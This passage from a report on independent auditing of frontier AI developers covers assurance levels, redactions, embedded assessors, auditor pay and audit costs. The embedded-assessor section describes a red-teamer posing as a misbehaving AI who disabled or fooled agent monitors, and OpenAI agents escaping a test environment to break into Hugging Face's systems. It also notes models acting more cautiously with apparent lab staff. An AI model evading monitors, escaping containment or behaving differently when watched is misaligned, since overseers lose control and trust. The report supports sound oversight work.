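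An auditor at AAL-1 can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but not those that require skilled elicitation. The auditor also can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirms that the tested model is the one in use. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, though not a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a rival government, for example if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development.

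These levels differ from the five depths of review. An AAL-1 auditor can run new tests (depth 5) while accepting the company's account of everything else. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and apparently count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

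They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, mainly because auditors would have to establish that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than checking the records supplied. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would have to account for how the company used its computing power to rule out hidden models. Methods for proving how a company trained a model still need research. Auditors would also have to keep monitoring the company, because a small change can invalidate a finding almost immediately.

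Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would most reassure an auditor are often the most sensitive. Cryptographic methods can let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but they need too much computing power to be practical at scale. Researchers have run evaluations that protected both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

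Some of these authors work for METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and other organisations that would get more work if auditing became normal. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what auditors can't yet do.

### Vetoes and redactions

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's May 2026 review or stop its publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions. METR describes the process as a pilot and wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

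A developer's veto over publication matters even for the reviews it doesn't block. Suppose reviewers write 100 reviews, 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable, and developers block 15 of the unfavourable ones. Of the 85 that appear, 94% are favourable, and readers can't tell from any one of them that others were blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. A public register of reviews would make this possible across the industry.

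METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a project it started in February 2026, shortly before it began the review. The four participating companies had no right to approve the public report. METR also states that the companies withheld no information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Redactions are harder to rule out, because some details could help competitors or attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He kept a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but not to redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko reports that Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, expects redactions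 to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

A reviewer who has seen both the full and public versions of a report can check the redactions. In 2025, METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report. It considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in the information outweighed them, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable overall, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some information about differences between its models. This kind of check gives readers more than the company's word to rely on, though they still have to trust METR.

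### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples.

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher found that changing one setting made the system misclassify agents' activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR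 thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The other example followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request a fuller set of transcripts. But even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

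The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations in November. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want the assessor to keep editorial control and the developer to have only a narrow right to redact. They also mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, which would in effect give it a veto.

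Embedding also makes capture more likely, where assessors come to see things as the company does. Chiodo says that assessors who have a badge and a desk and join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Banking and nuclear regulators also place inspectors inside the organisations they oversee, so the risk is familiar, but they have not necessarily solved it. AI assessors could rotate between companies, and colleagues who have never worked on site could review their conclusions. Planted flaws would also help reveal capture, because a captured assessor should start to miss more of them.

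Employee-like access might even change how the models behave. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. An embedded assessor should therefore test models under several identities, not just a staff account.

### Pay and the supply of reviewers

Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free model access and computing credits. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. METR needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models, and donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund people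 who find risks.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who pays the reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a safety case.

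AI auditors could similarly get their pay from insurers, a regulator's fund, or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one model, because there is little evidence on which would work best for AI. They note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same would need ten clients to keep each at 10%, which may be difficult in such a small industry.

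Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. A few hundred people might be enough for a handful of developers if their skills were interchangeable, but a biosafety expert can't replace a specialist in model deception. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading audits of companies they own shares in, but let them help if they disclose the shares. They also suggest training academics, who already have many of the skills.

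Accounting firms could supply more reviewers, though mostly with different skills. They already produce SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. For the more thorough type, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, which can mean opening many records, but this doesn't establish whether an AI model is dangerous. Desai describes a new offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents.

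The combination makes sense because the two kinds of firm have complementary skills, and an insurer loses money if it certifies agents that cause expensive failures. But the offering covers AI agents, not a frontier developer's argument about catastrophic risk. A buyer should check which parts of the resulting report rest on tests of the AI. Desai calls the offering promising and wants minimum qualifications and accreditation for assessors. Schellman already sells accredited assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. There is still a good case for disclosing conflicts of interest, including Schellman's.

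### Cost, delay and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act bill would require yearly audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and three audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to that. But the estimates may not include the developer's own staff time, and the same fee could stop a small company from releasing a product. It makes sense to require less of small companies whose models pose little risk, as long as someone independent has checked the test that shows the risk is low.

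Delay is a more serious objection. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of about 110 days between major model releases, so a four-month review could finish after the next model is out. They also judge that audits of models go out of date fastest, cost the most and interfere most with releases, while audits of governance are cheaper and last longer. A company that wants to limit cost and delay will therefore tend to choose governance audits, which reveal least about what its models can do. Reviewers could reduce the delay by examining governance once a year, agreeing on test methods before a model is ready, and leaving only the results for the last few weeks before release. Embedded assessors would save more time because they already know the systems.

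Skipping a review can also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily slowed model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found similar weaknesses before they caused harm, though nobody can show that an earlier review would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

Developers also fear that reviewers will leak their secrets. Other industries manage this risk with locked rooms, company-owned computers and checks on what leaves the building. In American patent cases, even the opposing side's experts can read a company's source code, but only on a secured computer, and they can't take copies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also wait before joining a competitor. If this restriction is strong enough, reviewers could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers,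 who may be able to move directly to a rival.

Those measures don't protect a developer from embarrassment or lawsuits. A court can order a company to hand over an investigator's report, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since a review that could never uncover anything embarrassing wouldn't reassure anyone. They also recognise that when review is voluntary, only the developers that agree to it take the risk. A legal duty that applied to every frontier developer would remove the advantage of refusing.
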